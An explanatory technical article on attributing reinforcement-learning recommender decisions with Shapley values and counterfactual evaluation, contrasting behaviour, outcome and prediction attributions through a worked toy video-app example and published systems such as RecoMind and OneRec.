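# Explaining reinforcement-learning recommenders with Shapley values and counterfactual evaluation

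## How a reinforcement-learning recommender chooses, and what there is to explain

A recommender system selects items such as videos, songs or products from a catalogue to show a user. Most recommenders use supervised learning. Engineers train a model on past behaviour to predict how the user will react to each item, often whether the user will click, and the system shows the items with the highest predictions. Fewer recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make a sequence of choices from the rewards that follow them. These recommenders pick items based on the reward they should bring over a longer period, such as the minutes a user spends watching before closing the app.

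Planning over a longer horizon makes a recommender's choices harder to explain. An engineer can check a click prediction against the next click, but the case for a long-term choice depends on later events and usually on a neural network that nobody can interpret directly. Two groups of methods address this problem. Shapley-value attributions, best known as SHAP, divide a system's output among its inputs. Counterfactual evaluation estimates what would have happened under a different choice or a different rule for choosing. Both require an exact description of the decision.

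### States, rewards and returns

A reinforcement-learning recommender is usually described as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step, the recommender observes a state, which is the information available about the user and the moment. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) represents a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values. An attribution assigns credit to these features. The recommender then takes an action, which can be a single item or a slate, a list of items recommended together. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) allows for both. The user's reaction yields a numerical reward, and the process moves to a new state.

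*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Pinterest's video feed. The state consists of the most recent videos, each paired with the user's reaction (such as a save or a hide), and a vector that summarises the user's interests. After each new video, the latest pair replaces the oldest. The session ends when the user leaves.

What counts as a reward is up to the designers. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, study a music feed and award 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the user heard. The return is the sum of rewards from a decision onwards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards:

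$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

Suppose a listener likes and finishes one track, hears half of the next without liking it, then likes and finishes a third. The rewards are 1.1, 0.05 and 1.1. With γ = 0.9, the value used in that study, the return from the first track is 1.1 + 0.045 + 0.891 = 2.036. Ben Ayed and colleagues set γ to 0.75. A reward five steps ahead keeps 59% of its weight at 0.9 but only 24% at 0.75, so what "long-run" means in a given system depends largely on the γ its designers chose.

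The recommendation policy, written π, gives for each state the probability of recommending each item. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return of recommending item *a* in state *s* now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\,\right]$$

The value of a state is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, $V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$. An action value depends on how users behave and on what the policy does later. A working system cannot observe it directly, so it uses a learned estimate, which can be wrong.

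In RecoMind, Ben Ayed and colleagues compare two models with nearly the same network, which makes the contrast with click prediction easy to see. The ordinary model predicts the user's immediate reaction to a video. The Q-network starts from the ordinary model's weights, with one more layer at the end, and training shifts its output towards the cumulative reward over the session. In a live test on 40 million users, one policy ranked videos by the predicted probability of an immediate save and the other by Q-value. With Q-value ranking, users watched 8.85% more videos, watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds, and saved 3.69% more. The Q-network learned in a simulator where the ordinary model supplied the users' reactions, which complicates any explanation of the system because the Q-values are estimates based on another model's estimates.

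A recommender can aim for long-term satisfaction without using reinforcement learning. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a Netflix ranker that does this with an ordinary ranking loss. Each training example carries a weight, which is higher for a viewing that tends to bring the member back to the service. The ranker scores every title in the catalogue but does not estimate the cumulative reward that follows from recommending it. Li and colleagues saw further gains from reinforcement-learning methods in preliminary experiments, but put them off because of the cost of training.

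### Systems in use

OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, is the clearest case of a system in regular service. It handles about a quarter of the requests in the company's main app and its Lite version, according to *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025). For the reinforcement-learning part of training, the system generates 512 candidate videos for each user in a 1% sample. A separate reward model scores every candidate for that user, and training raises the probability of candidates that score above their group's average.

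*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the successor, which the team tested on 5% of traffic. Its reward comes from real viewing. The method compares the time a user spent on a video with the time the same user spent on earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter by this measure score +1, videos the user explicitly disliked score −1, and the rest score 0.

Matveev and colleagues object that OneRec aligns its policy with a reward model and does not optimise long-term reward. The training formulas of both versions seem to support this objection, because each scores one video at a time and adds nothing for what the user watches afterwards. The return therefore has a single term, and the action value is just the expected immediate reward. OneRec is a widely used recommender trained by reinforcement learning, but an explanation of its choices should not claim that it picked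 a video for its effect on later viewing.

Kuaishou has also tried a longer horizon. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a model the company trained on the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and an author. Kuaishou ran the model for 20% of users of a live-streaming feed from July to October 2024, then for 20% of users of its short-video feed, where weekly retention rose by 0.021%. This model and RecoMind come closer to using a return in the full sense, though the published results for both come from large live tests. Older systems, such as the one Google researchers described for YouTube in 2019, are no longer current, although Matveev and colleagues still start from the YouTube method of learning from logged data.

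### Logs and propensities

A useful log record from a live recommender contains the state, the item shown, the rewards that followed and the propensity, which is the probability that the logging policy (the policy in use at the time) would choose that item. The estimators that evaluate other policies from old data use the propensity to reweight records, so those policies are harder to evaluate when it is missing.

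Sometimes the propensity follows from the design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) covers a policy that decides whether to send a user a notification, on the basis of two action values:

$$\pi(\text{send}\mid s)=\sigma\big(Q(s,\text{send})-Q(s,\text{drop})\big)$$

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability of sending is 0.5 when both actions have the same value, and about 0.73 when the value of sending is higher by 1. Even here, a controller adjusts a threshold on the probability to keep the overall rate of sending steady. The log should record the probability of sending after all these adjustments.

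In other systems, the propensity is unavailable for at least some of the data. OneRec-V2 trains on a mix of videos generated by OneRec and videos from Kuaishou's older multi-stage pipeline. For OneRec's videos, the team uses the generation probability at the time of display. The older pipeline is too complex for the team to obtain this probability, so they substitute the current model's own probability, which amounts to applying no correction. Matveev and colleagues, who use a public music dataset, train a separate model to estimate how likely the original platform was to recommend each track, but this estimate introduces its own error.

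The log of a deterministic policy can also be of little use. In the Pinterest test, the policy always chose the video with the highest Q-value, so the propensity of every logged choice is 1, and the log contains no data on how users in exactly the same state would have responded to another video.

### The example recommender

The later calculations use an example small enough to work out by hand, a video app that offers the user either a short clip or a film. The recommender observes two features: F is 1 if the user finished the last clip and 0 if not, and E is 1 in the evening and 0 at other times. Its policy offers the clip with probability 0.9 when F = 1 and 0.1 when F = 0, regardless of E. The reward is viewing time, with no discount, so an action's value is the expected viewing minutes for the rest of the session.

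| State (F, E) | Share of visited states | Probability of clip | Minutes after clip | Minutes after film | Expected minutes under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 9.4 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 | 8 | 7.8 |
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 | 8 | 7.8 |

The last column is the state value, which for (1,1) is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 minutes. The average over all visited states is 8.6 minutes. The policy does slightly worse than the best available one, which would always choose the better item and yield 10 minutes instead of 9.4 when F = 1, and 8 instead of 7.8 when F = 0. But because the policy sometimes chooses the other item, the log contains evidence about both items in every state.

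The state to explain is (1,1), in which an evening user has just finished a clip. The app most likely offers another clip. Someone might want to know how much of that choice is due to the finished clip and how much to the time of day.

Two details of the set-up matter later. F and E agree in 80% of visited states, so the hour predicts fairly well whether the user finished the last clip, even though the policy does not use the hour. No state recurs within a session, so changing the app's behaviour in (1,1) alone would leave the 10 and the 4 minutes unchanged.

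A click predictor could easily rank the items differently. Suppose users tapped on clips more often than on films, whatever their state. A system trained on taps would then always offer clips, even to users with F = 0, who watch for two minutes longer in total after a film than after a clip.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. In machine learning, the participants are the features and the proceeds are an output. For a recommender, that output may be the probability of recommending an item, the return that follows, or a model's estimate of that return.

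The calculation starts from a characteristic function *v*. For every subset *S* of the *n* features in the full set *N*, *v(S)* is what the output would be if only the features in *S* were known. Now let the features become known one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output moves when feature *i* arrives. The Shapley value of *i* is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

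$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula for F becomes

$$\phi_F=\tfrac12\big[v(\{F\})-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\{F,E\})-v(\{E\})\big]$$

The formula for E is the same with the letters exchanged. When the two values are added, the terms with a single feature cancel and leave $v(\{F,E\})-v(\varnothing)$. That is an instance of the first of four properties, or axioms, that pin the Shapley value down:

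- Efficiency: the values of all features add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the full output less the output with nothing known.
- Linearity: if an output is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those two.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them receive equal values.
- Nullity: a feature that never changes the output, whatever else is known, receives zero.

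No other rule satisfies all four axioms. Consider a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group *T* is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside *T* receive nothing by nullity, members receive equal shares by symmetry, and the shares add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member receives 1/|*T*|. Every characteristic function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of such games plus a constant, so linearity then determines the shares for every game.

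The theorem assumes that *v* is given, but *v* is hard to define for a trained model. The value $v(\{E\})$ is the output when E is known and F is unknown, but the policy needs both inputs to run. The nullity axiom gives limited guidance on how to define *v*. The policy in the example ignores E, but if *v* uses the hour to infer the missing F, then E changes the value of *v* and is not a null feature.

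Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They defined *v(S)* as the model's expected output given the features in *S*. They showed that several existing explanation methods, including LIME, approximate a model near one input by a sum of feature contributions. They also showed that, within this class, only the Shapley values meet a short list of requirements close to the axioms above. They gave ways to estimate the values, because the number of subsets doubles with each feature, from four in the example to more than a million for twenty features. Saulières notes that SHAP was first used to explain classifiers, and researchers later applied it to reinforcement learning.

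### Three uses of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" covers three different questions about a recommender, and they call for different evidence.

One kind of counterfactual concerns a change to the input. Saulières describes a counterfactual explanation as one that finds which part of the input must change to change the model's output. In the strict sense, it is the smallest such change. For the state (1,1), that part is F, which records whether the user finished the last clip. If the user had not finished it, the probability of a clip would have been 0.1 and the film would have been the likely offer. Changing only the hour would have made no difference. An analyst can establish this by running the policy on an altered input, without data on how users respond, so the explanation gives no information about viewing time.

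A counterfactual can also change the action, so that the recommender offers a different item in the same state. Offering the film in (1,1) would have led to 4 expected minutes instead of 10. This is a claim about users, and the log supports it only indirectly because, as Matveev and colleagues point out, the reward is known only for the actions that the logging policy took. In a thousand visits to (1,1), the policy offered a clip about nine hundred times and a film about a hundred times. The film visits show what happens on average after a film, but not what the user in any particular clip visit would have done if offered a film.

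The last question is what return a different policy would have achieved across all users and states. Off-policy evaluation, which some authors call counterfactual policy evaluation, addresses this question. Take a rule that always offers the clip. If the app applied it to one decision and then went back to its usual policy, the table shows that the return would be 10 minutes when F = 1 and 6 when F = 0, an average of 8 against the current 8.6. If the app applied the rule throughout, the proportion of users reaching each state would also change, and the minutes in the table might no longer hold because they assume the current policy afterwards. Chen and colleagues observe that evaluators of recommenders often avoid this difficulty by treating each recommendation as a separate decision, which can lead to errors when one action affects the next.

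## Choosing the question: behaviour, outcome or prediction

An analyst has to choose which output to attribute before calculating any Shapley values. Suppose the example app has just offered an evening user a second clip, and the user asks why. The question may be about the app's behaviour, or why it was so much more likely to offer a clip than a film. It may be about the outcome, or how much viewing time the app gained by using the hour and whether the user finished the last clip. Or it may be about a prediction, such as why the app predicts 9.4 more minutes of viewing. The same two features can receive different credit in each case, sometimes with opposite signs.

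Beechey, Smith and Şimşek separated these questions in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and argued that earlier work had confused them. They call their framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). They extended it in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which names the three targets behaviour, outcome and prediction.

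Saulières instead sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. This classification does not specify which output to attribute.

### The three characteristic functions

Each target has its own characteristic function. For a state *s* and a subset *S* of its features, let $s_S$ be the values of those features in *s*. All three functions use $p^\pi(s'\mid s_S)$, the share of visits that go to *s′* among all visits to states that agree with *s* on the features in *S*. Averaging over those states is conditional removal. The framework would also allow marginal removal, which draws the values of the features outside *S* independently of those in *S*.

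Behaviour attribution starts from the expected probability of recommending item *a*, given the known features:

$$\pi_S(a\mid s)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_S)\,\pi(a\mid s')$$

If every feature is known, this is the policy's own probability. If none is known, it is the average probability of the item over all visited states. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other rule limited to the features in *S* has a smaller expected squared difference in probability from the original policy. The probabilities add up to 1 over the items, so $\pi_S$, called the partial-information policy for *S*, is itself a policy that a recommender could run.

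The function uses probabilities because items have no meaningful average. Some earlier studies applied SHAP directly to the action a policy returns. That works for a steering angle, but in a catalogue the average of items 3 and 7 is item 5, which may be unrelated to both. *ReShap* (2026) is a recent method for explaining behaviour. It runs a trained policy, records each state and action, and computes Shapley values for every recorded state to show how the features drive the policy's decisions. It then fits simpler models, such as decision trees, to imitate the policy.

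Outcome attribution asks what return the partial-information policy would earn. The recommender follows $\pi_S$ whenever it is in state *s* and its normal policy everywhere else, and the characteristic function is the expected return from *s*:

$$v_{\text{out}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\dots\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\ \pi_S\text{ in }s,\ \pi\text{ elsewhere}\right]$$

Because the missing information affects choices in *s* only, any change in the return must come from those choices. If *s* cannot recur, as in the example app, the function reduces to a weighted average of action values:

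$$v_{\text{out}}(S)=\sum_a \pi_S(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

If *s* can recur, the missing information does harm at every visit. Beechey and colleagues give an example in which an agent crosses a small grid and receives a reward of −1 per move and +10 at the goal. From one square the right move is east, and a move north leaves the agent where it is. If the agent knows neither coordinate, it goes east with probability 1/7, so it needs seven moves on average to leave a square it would normally leave in one. Its expected return from that square falls from 6 to 0.

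Prediction attribution replaces the policy's probabilities with an estimate of the state value, $\hat V^\pi$:

$$v_{\text{pred}}(S)=\sum_{s'}p^\pi(s'\mid s_S)\,\hat V^\pi(s')$$

The estimate may come from the recommender's own network or from an outside observer's model. Features are removed only from the forecaster's input, so the recommender still uses all of its features. The function gives the best guess, based on the features in *S*, of the model's forecast with all features. The same construction works for an estimated action value.

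### Two junctions

Beechey and colleagues use the example of a vehicle that follows road signs to its destination to show how the targets differ. The sign at the first junction points right and shows 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. The vehicle turns right, then left, and arrives. Each move gives a reward of −1 and arrival adds 10, without discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination by an equally long route. Turning right at the second junction takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1.

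Half of the vehicle's decisions happen at each junction, so with nothing known the probability of turning right is 0.5. Either feature is enough to identify the first junction, and either one alone raises the probability to 1. In the behaviour attribution at the first junction, direction therefore receives

$$\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

and distance receives the same.

The return from the first junction is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns, so the outcome function has the same value for every subset of features and both features receive 0. At the second junction, a vehicle without either feature turns left half the time and has an expected return of ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4. Either feature alone restores the return to 9, so each receives ½(9 − 4) + ½(9 − 9) = 2.5.

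A forecaster who does not know which junction the vehicle has reached would predict a return of 8.5. Knowing either feature corrects the forecast to 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. The two features share this change equally, so each gets a credit of −0.25 at the first junction and +0.25 at the second.

| Target | Credit to each feature, first junction | Credit to each feature, second junction |
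|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The behaviour attribution is the same at both junctions, although only the second sign affects the return. An engineer who took behaviour attribution as a measure of usefulness would maintain both signs with equal care. The vehicle turned right because of the first sign, so it would also be a mistake to read the zeros in the outcome row as evidence that the vehicle ignored that sign.

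Direction and distance receive equal credit, even though the vehicle follows only the arrows, because under conditional removal the distance identifies the junction and therefore the turn. In a variant of the example, the agent turns at random whenever it cannot see the arrow, and direction receives all the credit: 0.5 for the right turn at the first junction and 5 for the return at the second. Both features still receive 0 for the return at the first junction. The assumption about missing features changes how direction and distance share the credit, but the gap between behaviour and outcome remains.

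### When a feature helps the choice but not the return

Behaviour and outcome attributions can differ even when the choice of move matters, not only when two routes are equally good. In one of the 2023 grid examples, Beechey and colleagues compare the two attributions in a square where the best move is north. The x-coordinate adds more than the y-coordinate to the probability of going north, but both add the same amount to the return because the x-coordinate also makes the worst move more likely. Similarly, a behaviour attribution for a single item may credit a feature for making the best film more likely without showing that the feature also makes the worst film more likely.

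A feature can receive negative outcome credit even in a recommender that uses its features well. In the grid where missing information led the agent to make six extra moves, there is another square from which the agent should go north. The expected return from that square is 6.83 with neither coordinate known, 7 with x known, 6.5 with y known and 7 with both. The Shapley values are +0.33 for x and −0.17 for y. Knowing only y raises the probability of a wasted move from 1/7 to 1/3. Once x is known, also knowing y does not change the expected return, so deleting y from the agent's input would not raise it. A negative outcome attribution is therefore a poor reason to remove a feature from a recommender.

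### The objection to explaining a value function

Several research groups have explained agents by running SHAP on the value function. This is easy because a value network maps features to a number, just as a click predictor does. Beechey and colleagues object that the result does not explain the agent's performance. A value function estimates the return of a policy that has all its features. If the agent lost a feature, it might act differently and earn a different return, and the value function does not account for that change.

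One of two counterexamples is a grid of four squares. The best move is always north, and its action value is 8 in the two lower squares and 9 in the two upper ones. If neither coordinate is known, the forecast of this value is 8.5. In a lower square, learning the y-coordinate reduces the forecast by 0.5 whether or not x is known, so y receives an attribution of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 whichever coordinates it observed, so the outcome attribution for y is 0.

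The other counterexample is noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. An agent that plays optimally always draws, so the value of every position is 0 and all nine squares receive zero prediction credit. In one position, the agent must block a line or lose, and the outcome attribution gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, which show where to block.

The objection follows from the definitions, so it holds for any agent, but its practical importance is harder to judge. Both counterexamples are extreme, with a constant policy in one and a constant value in the other. The authors acknowledge that such problems are uncommon, so they compare the two attributions in larger problems, including a random grid of 80 states, and find persistent differences. These results show that the methods measure different things, but not how often a person would make a worse decision after reading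 the wrong attribution. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

The example app is a fairer test because neither its policy nor its value is constant. We use the state (0,0), a daytime user who did not finish the last clip, and assume that the value estimates are exact.

| Known features | Forecast in minutes (prediction) | Probability of clip (behaviour) | Minutes earned in (0,0) (outcome) |
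|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 0.5 | 7 |
| E only | 8.12 | 0.26 | 7.48 |
| F only | 7.8 | 0.1 | 7.8 |
| F and E | 7.8 | 0.1 | 7.8 |

For prediction, F receives ½(7.8 − 8.6) + ½(7.8 − 8.12) = −0.56 minutes and E receives −0.24. For outcome, F receives ½(7.8 − 7) + ½(7.8 − 7.48) = +0.56 and E receives +0.24. The sizes match only because of the numbers in this example. The unfinished clip lowers the prediction for the session, but it is useful to the app because it indicates that a film is the better offer. F therefore improves performance by about half a minute in this state. An engineer who ran SHAP on the value function and took the result as a measure of performance would wrongly conclude that F lowers it by about that much.

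The same reversal appears in a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind that Beechey and colleagues analyse. The agent must guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue receives positive credit for the agent's next guess and for the return, because it rules out some codes. It receives negative credit for the prediction, because two codes remain possible and a clue of zero would have left only one.

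The criticism goes too far in one respect. The 2023 paper claims that explanations of a value function have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent". A dice game in the 2025 paper seems to be a counterexample. The agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either or both. After each decision, the game ends with probability 0.5, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the dice then total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. In all 36 states, a die has negative prediction credit exactly when the policy re-rolls it.

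That match probably depends on the game. The agent can replace each die separately, so a die that lowers the forecast is also one worth changing. A recommender cannot change how the user reacted to the last clip. Still, the dice game shows that prediction attributions can be informative about behaviour, and the 2025 paper treats prediction as a legitimate target in its own right. The objection still applies to presenting an explanation of a forecast as an explanation of the agent's choices or results.

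The warning needs qualifying when a recommender ranks items by estimated action value, as in the Pinterest test, because the estimates then determine the choice. Even so, only the differences between items' estimates affect the choice, and an attribution of one item's action value does not isolate them. If finishing a clip raised the estimate for every item by five minutes, for example, that feature would receive large credit for the winning item's estimate but have no effect on the ranking.

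Outcome attribution is also harder to apply to a live recommender, because the operator has to estimate the return from items that the policy seldom shows. In the toy problems, researchers can calculate or simulate what would follow from every action. The number of estimates is also large. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) counts a separate estimation problem for every combination of a state and a subset of features, and proposes a single learned model to cover them all. If an engineer fills in the missing returns from the recommender's own Q-network, the outcome attribution inherits that network's errors. It still measures something different from a prediction attribution, because it lets the choice change when a feature is missing, but it is no longer independent evidence about users.

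### Matching the method to the person asking

Engineers, auditors and users tend to ask different questions because they can act on different answers. A user can change a setting or ignore a recommendation, and mostly needs to know what prompted it. An engineer may want to repair a value estimate, for which prediction attribution is the natural tool. An auditor has to be more careful with behaviour credit, because conditional removal can give credit to a feature such as the user's age when it is associated with an input the policy uses, even if the policy never uses age itself. Running the policy on inputs that differ only in age tests whether it uses age directly.

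| Who asks | Question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What about me made the app likely to offer a clip? | Behaviour attribution | The policy and a record of visited states |
| User | What would have had to be different for the app to offer a film? | Counterfactual explanation | The policy |
| Engineer | Which features did the app need in order to choose well in this state? | Outcome attribution | The policy, visited states and the return from each item in this state |
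| Engineer | Why is the value estimate for this state so low? | Prediction attribution | The value model and visited states |
| Engineer | Why did the clip rank above the film? | Attribution of the difference between the two items | The scores that produced the ranking |
| Engineer | What is the hour worth across the whole service? | Off-policy evaluation of the policy without the hour | Logged rewards and propensities |
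| Auditor | Does the policy use age directly? | Counterfactual test on inputs that differ only in age | The policy |
| Auditor | How closely is age tied to what the app offers, directly or through other features? | Behaviour attribution with conditional removal | The policy and visited states |
| Auditor | Would a proposed alternative policy bring a higher return? | Off-policy evaluation | Logged rewards and propensities |

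## Setting up a Shapley attribution for a recommendation

The Shapley formula determines the attribution once an analyst has defined a characteristic function, which requires four decisions: which output to explain, what counts as a feature, which population of states to compare against, and what it means for a feature to be unknown. Software often makes the last decision by default, and the default can greatly change the attribution. In the example app, one common setting gives the hour 30% of the credit for offering a clip and another gives it none.

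### Which output to explain

A Shapley attribution can explain the probability of recommending an item even when the policy is deterministic. The probability is then 1 or 0 in each state, and its average over many states is the share of visits in which the policy picks the item. In state (1,1), the example policy offers a clip with probability 0.9. The average over all visited states is 0.5, so the features' Shapley values sum to the difference, 0.4.

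When a policy always picks the item with the highest action value, that item has probability 1 whether it leads by a second or by an hour, so the probability doesn't show how close the decision was. Attributing the action value instead preserves that information. The clip's action value is 10 minutes in state (1,1) and averages 8 minutes over visited states. Conditional removal attributes 1.4 of the 2 extra minutes to F and 0.6 to E. This explains the clip's value but not its lead over the film.

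An item's place in a slate is harder to explain because it depends on the scores of all the competing items. The analyst can explain the item's score, its rank, or whether it appears in the slate. If the analyst chooses the last of these and the slate has five places, a feature that lifts a film from 40th to 6th gets no credit for doing so, and the feature that then lifts it to 5th gets all the credit.

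The output to be explained can also be the whole slate. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations of single items with explanations of whole lists, using SHAP and ten other methods. One test, on film data, removed each user's past films in ten equal steps and checked the top three recommendations after each step. When the films with the highest SHAP values were removed first, the recommended film stayed in the top three at 18% of the steps, compared with 50% when those with the lowest values were removed first. For whole lists, 27% of the original three films remained when the highest-valued films were removed first, and 38% when the lowest were. SHAP seems to find the influential films, but a single set of SHAP values for a slate separates them less sharply, perhaps because different recommendations depend on different parts of the history.

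### What counts as a feature

Most real recommenders have a more complex state than two yes-or-no inputs. The state in Pinterest's video feed combines recent videos and reactions with a vector of the user's interests. A network turns each video into an embedding, a list of learned numbers that tends to be similar for similar items. An analyst could calculate a Shapley value for each of those numbers, but nobody knows what the individual numbers mean. It is better to treat the past items as the features and the embedding as part of the model. Nguyen and colleagues do this with a vector that has one entry for every item in the catalogue, set to 1 if the user has interacted with that item. User attributes such as country, and context such as the hour or the device, can also be features.

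If the analyst removes a video from the sequence but doesn't update inputs computed from the same history, such as the interest vector, those inputs will still reflect the video, and its credit will probably come out too low. The analyst can either recompute the vector for every subset or list it as a separate feature and accept that it will receive some of the videos' credit.

Empty places in a history are feature values too. In the Mastermind game that Beechey and colleagues analysed, the board has 16 features, and a marker fills the unused squares. Before the first guess, the empty bottom row receives large positive credit for the agent's choice because it indicates that the game is at its start. A new user's empty history could likewise receive credit for the recommendation of a popular video.

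With hundreds of past items, the credits for single items are often too small and too numerous to read, so an analyst may want to group items by genre, creator or session. Grouping also changes how much credit the items receive. Suppose an app raises the probability of offering a cooking video by 0.6 if it is evening and at least one of the last two videos was about cooking. A user has watched two cooking videos and opens the app in the evening, and the analyst treats an unknown feature as absent. Of the six orders in which the hour and the two videos can become known, the hour completes the condition in four and each video in one, so the hour receives 0.4 and each video 0.1. If the analyst groups the two videos, the hour and the group receive 0.3 each.

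If the two videos are treated as a single feature, the cooking history, only two orders remain, and the history and the hour each receive 0.3. The videos received 0.2 between them as separate features, so grouping them moves 0.1 of the credit from the hour to the videos, although the app has not changed. If the app had required both videos to be about cooking, grouping would instead reduce the videos' share from 0.4 to 0.3, because the three features would each receive 0.2 separately, while the history and the hour would each receive 0.3.

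A group's credit equals the sum of its members' credits if the group's effect on the output simply adds to the effect of everything else. Otherwise, the two can differ. An analyst who wants to say how much a user's cooking history mattered should therefore define the group before the calculation. Adding up single-video credits afterwards measures something slightly different, because each video is then a separate player alongside the hour.

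Grouping also helps when features are closely related. A video and the user's reaction to it belong in one feature, because separating them could produce inputs such as a "hide" attached to a video the user saved. In the example app, a single feature made of F and E receives the full 0.4 whichever way the analyst removes it, but this number doesn't show whether the finished clip or the hour was responsible.

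### The reference population

The value when nothing is known, $v(\varnothing)$, is an average over some population of states, and the credits add up to the difference between the value when everything is known and that average. Beechey and colleagues average over the states that the policy visits. They criticise an earlier study for applying SHAP to action probabilities without specifying the distribution, because readers are likely to misinterpret the result.

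For a recommender, the states to average over usually come from a log. If the log has one entry per visit, someone who opens the app thirty times in a day appears thirty times, so the average describes a typical visit rather than a typical user. A log from an older policy contains the states that policy led users to, which may no longer be common.

If the analyst narrows the population to evening visits, the attribution for the user in (1,1) explains only why a clip was more likely for this user than for evening users in general. The average probability of a clip in the evening is 0.74, which leaves a difference of 0.16 to attribute. F receives all of it because E is the same throughout. Comparing the same user with daytime visits gives a difference of 0.64, but conditional removal is then undefined because no state in the population has E = 1.

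Sampling every combination of features equally often, instead of using the log, would also change the attribution. F and E would then be independent, and F would receive 0.40 and E would receive nothing under either kind of removal. Any credit E receives in the example therefore comes from the dependence between F and E among the logged users.

The reference can even be a single state, called a baseline, in which case the analyst replaces each unknown feature with its baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, recommend this approach and show how to choose a baseline that suits the reader. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, so that only changeable features can receive credit. In the example app, a natural baseline for (1,1) is (0,1), the same evening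 without the finished clip. The probability of a clip at this baseline is 0.1, and F receives the entire difference of 0.8.

Nguyen and colleagues set past items to zero, so their baseline is an empty history. In their vectors, a zero marks an item the user has not interacted with. In other systems, a blank may have no such meaning. Beechey and colleagues point out that an agent can't be expected to treat a placeholder as missing information unless its training included such placeholders.

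### How to make a feature unknown

*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists baseline, marginal and conditional removal as the three most popular ways to remove features. Marginal removal copies the unknown features from any state in the population, whether or not the combination makes sense, while conditional removal copies them only from states that agree with the known features.

The copied features should all come from the same state. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are either both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. Its average output is 0.5. If an analyst draws the two features separately, the average falls to 0.25, so even the total to be divided among the features is wrong.

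Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but approximated it by assuming independent features, which amounts to marginal removal. Beechey and colleagues note that earlier studies of reinforcement learning inherited this assumption from the SHAP package. A published SHAP explanation of a policy therefore probably uses marginal removal, even if the paper describes conditional removal.

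The two give different answers in state (1,1). Under conditional removal, knowing only that it is evening makes a finished clip more likely. Four in five evening visits follow a finished clip, so the expected probability of offering a clip is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The credits are

$$\phi_F=\tfrac12(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.74)=0.28$$

$$\phi_E=\tfrac12(0.74-0.5)+\tfrac12(0.9-0.9)=0.12$$

Under marginal removal, the analyst fixes the hour at evening but draws F from all visits, half of which follow a finished clip. The expected probability stays at 0.5, so E receives 0 and F receives the full 0.40.

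Conditional removal gives the following results for the three targets:

| Target | Neither known | E only | F only | Both known | Credit to F | Credit to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of clip | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Outcome: minutes earned in (1,1) | 7 | 8.44 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 1.68 | 0.72 |
| Prediction: forecast in minutes | 8.6 | 9.08 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

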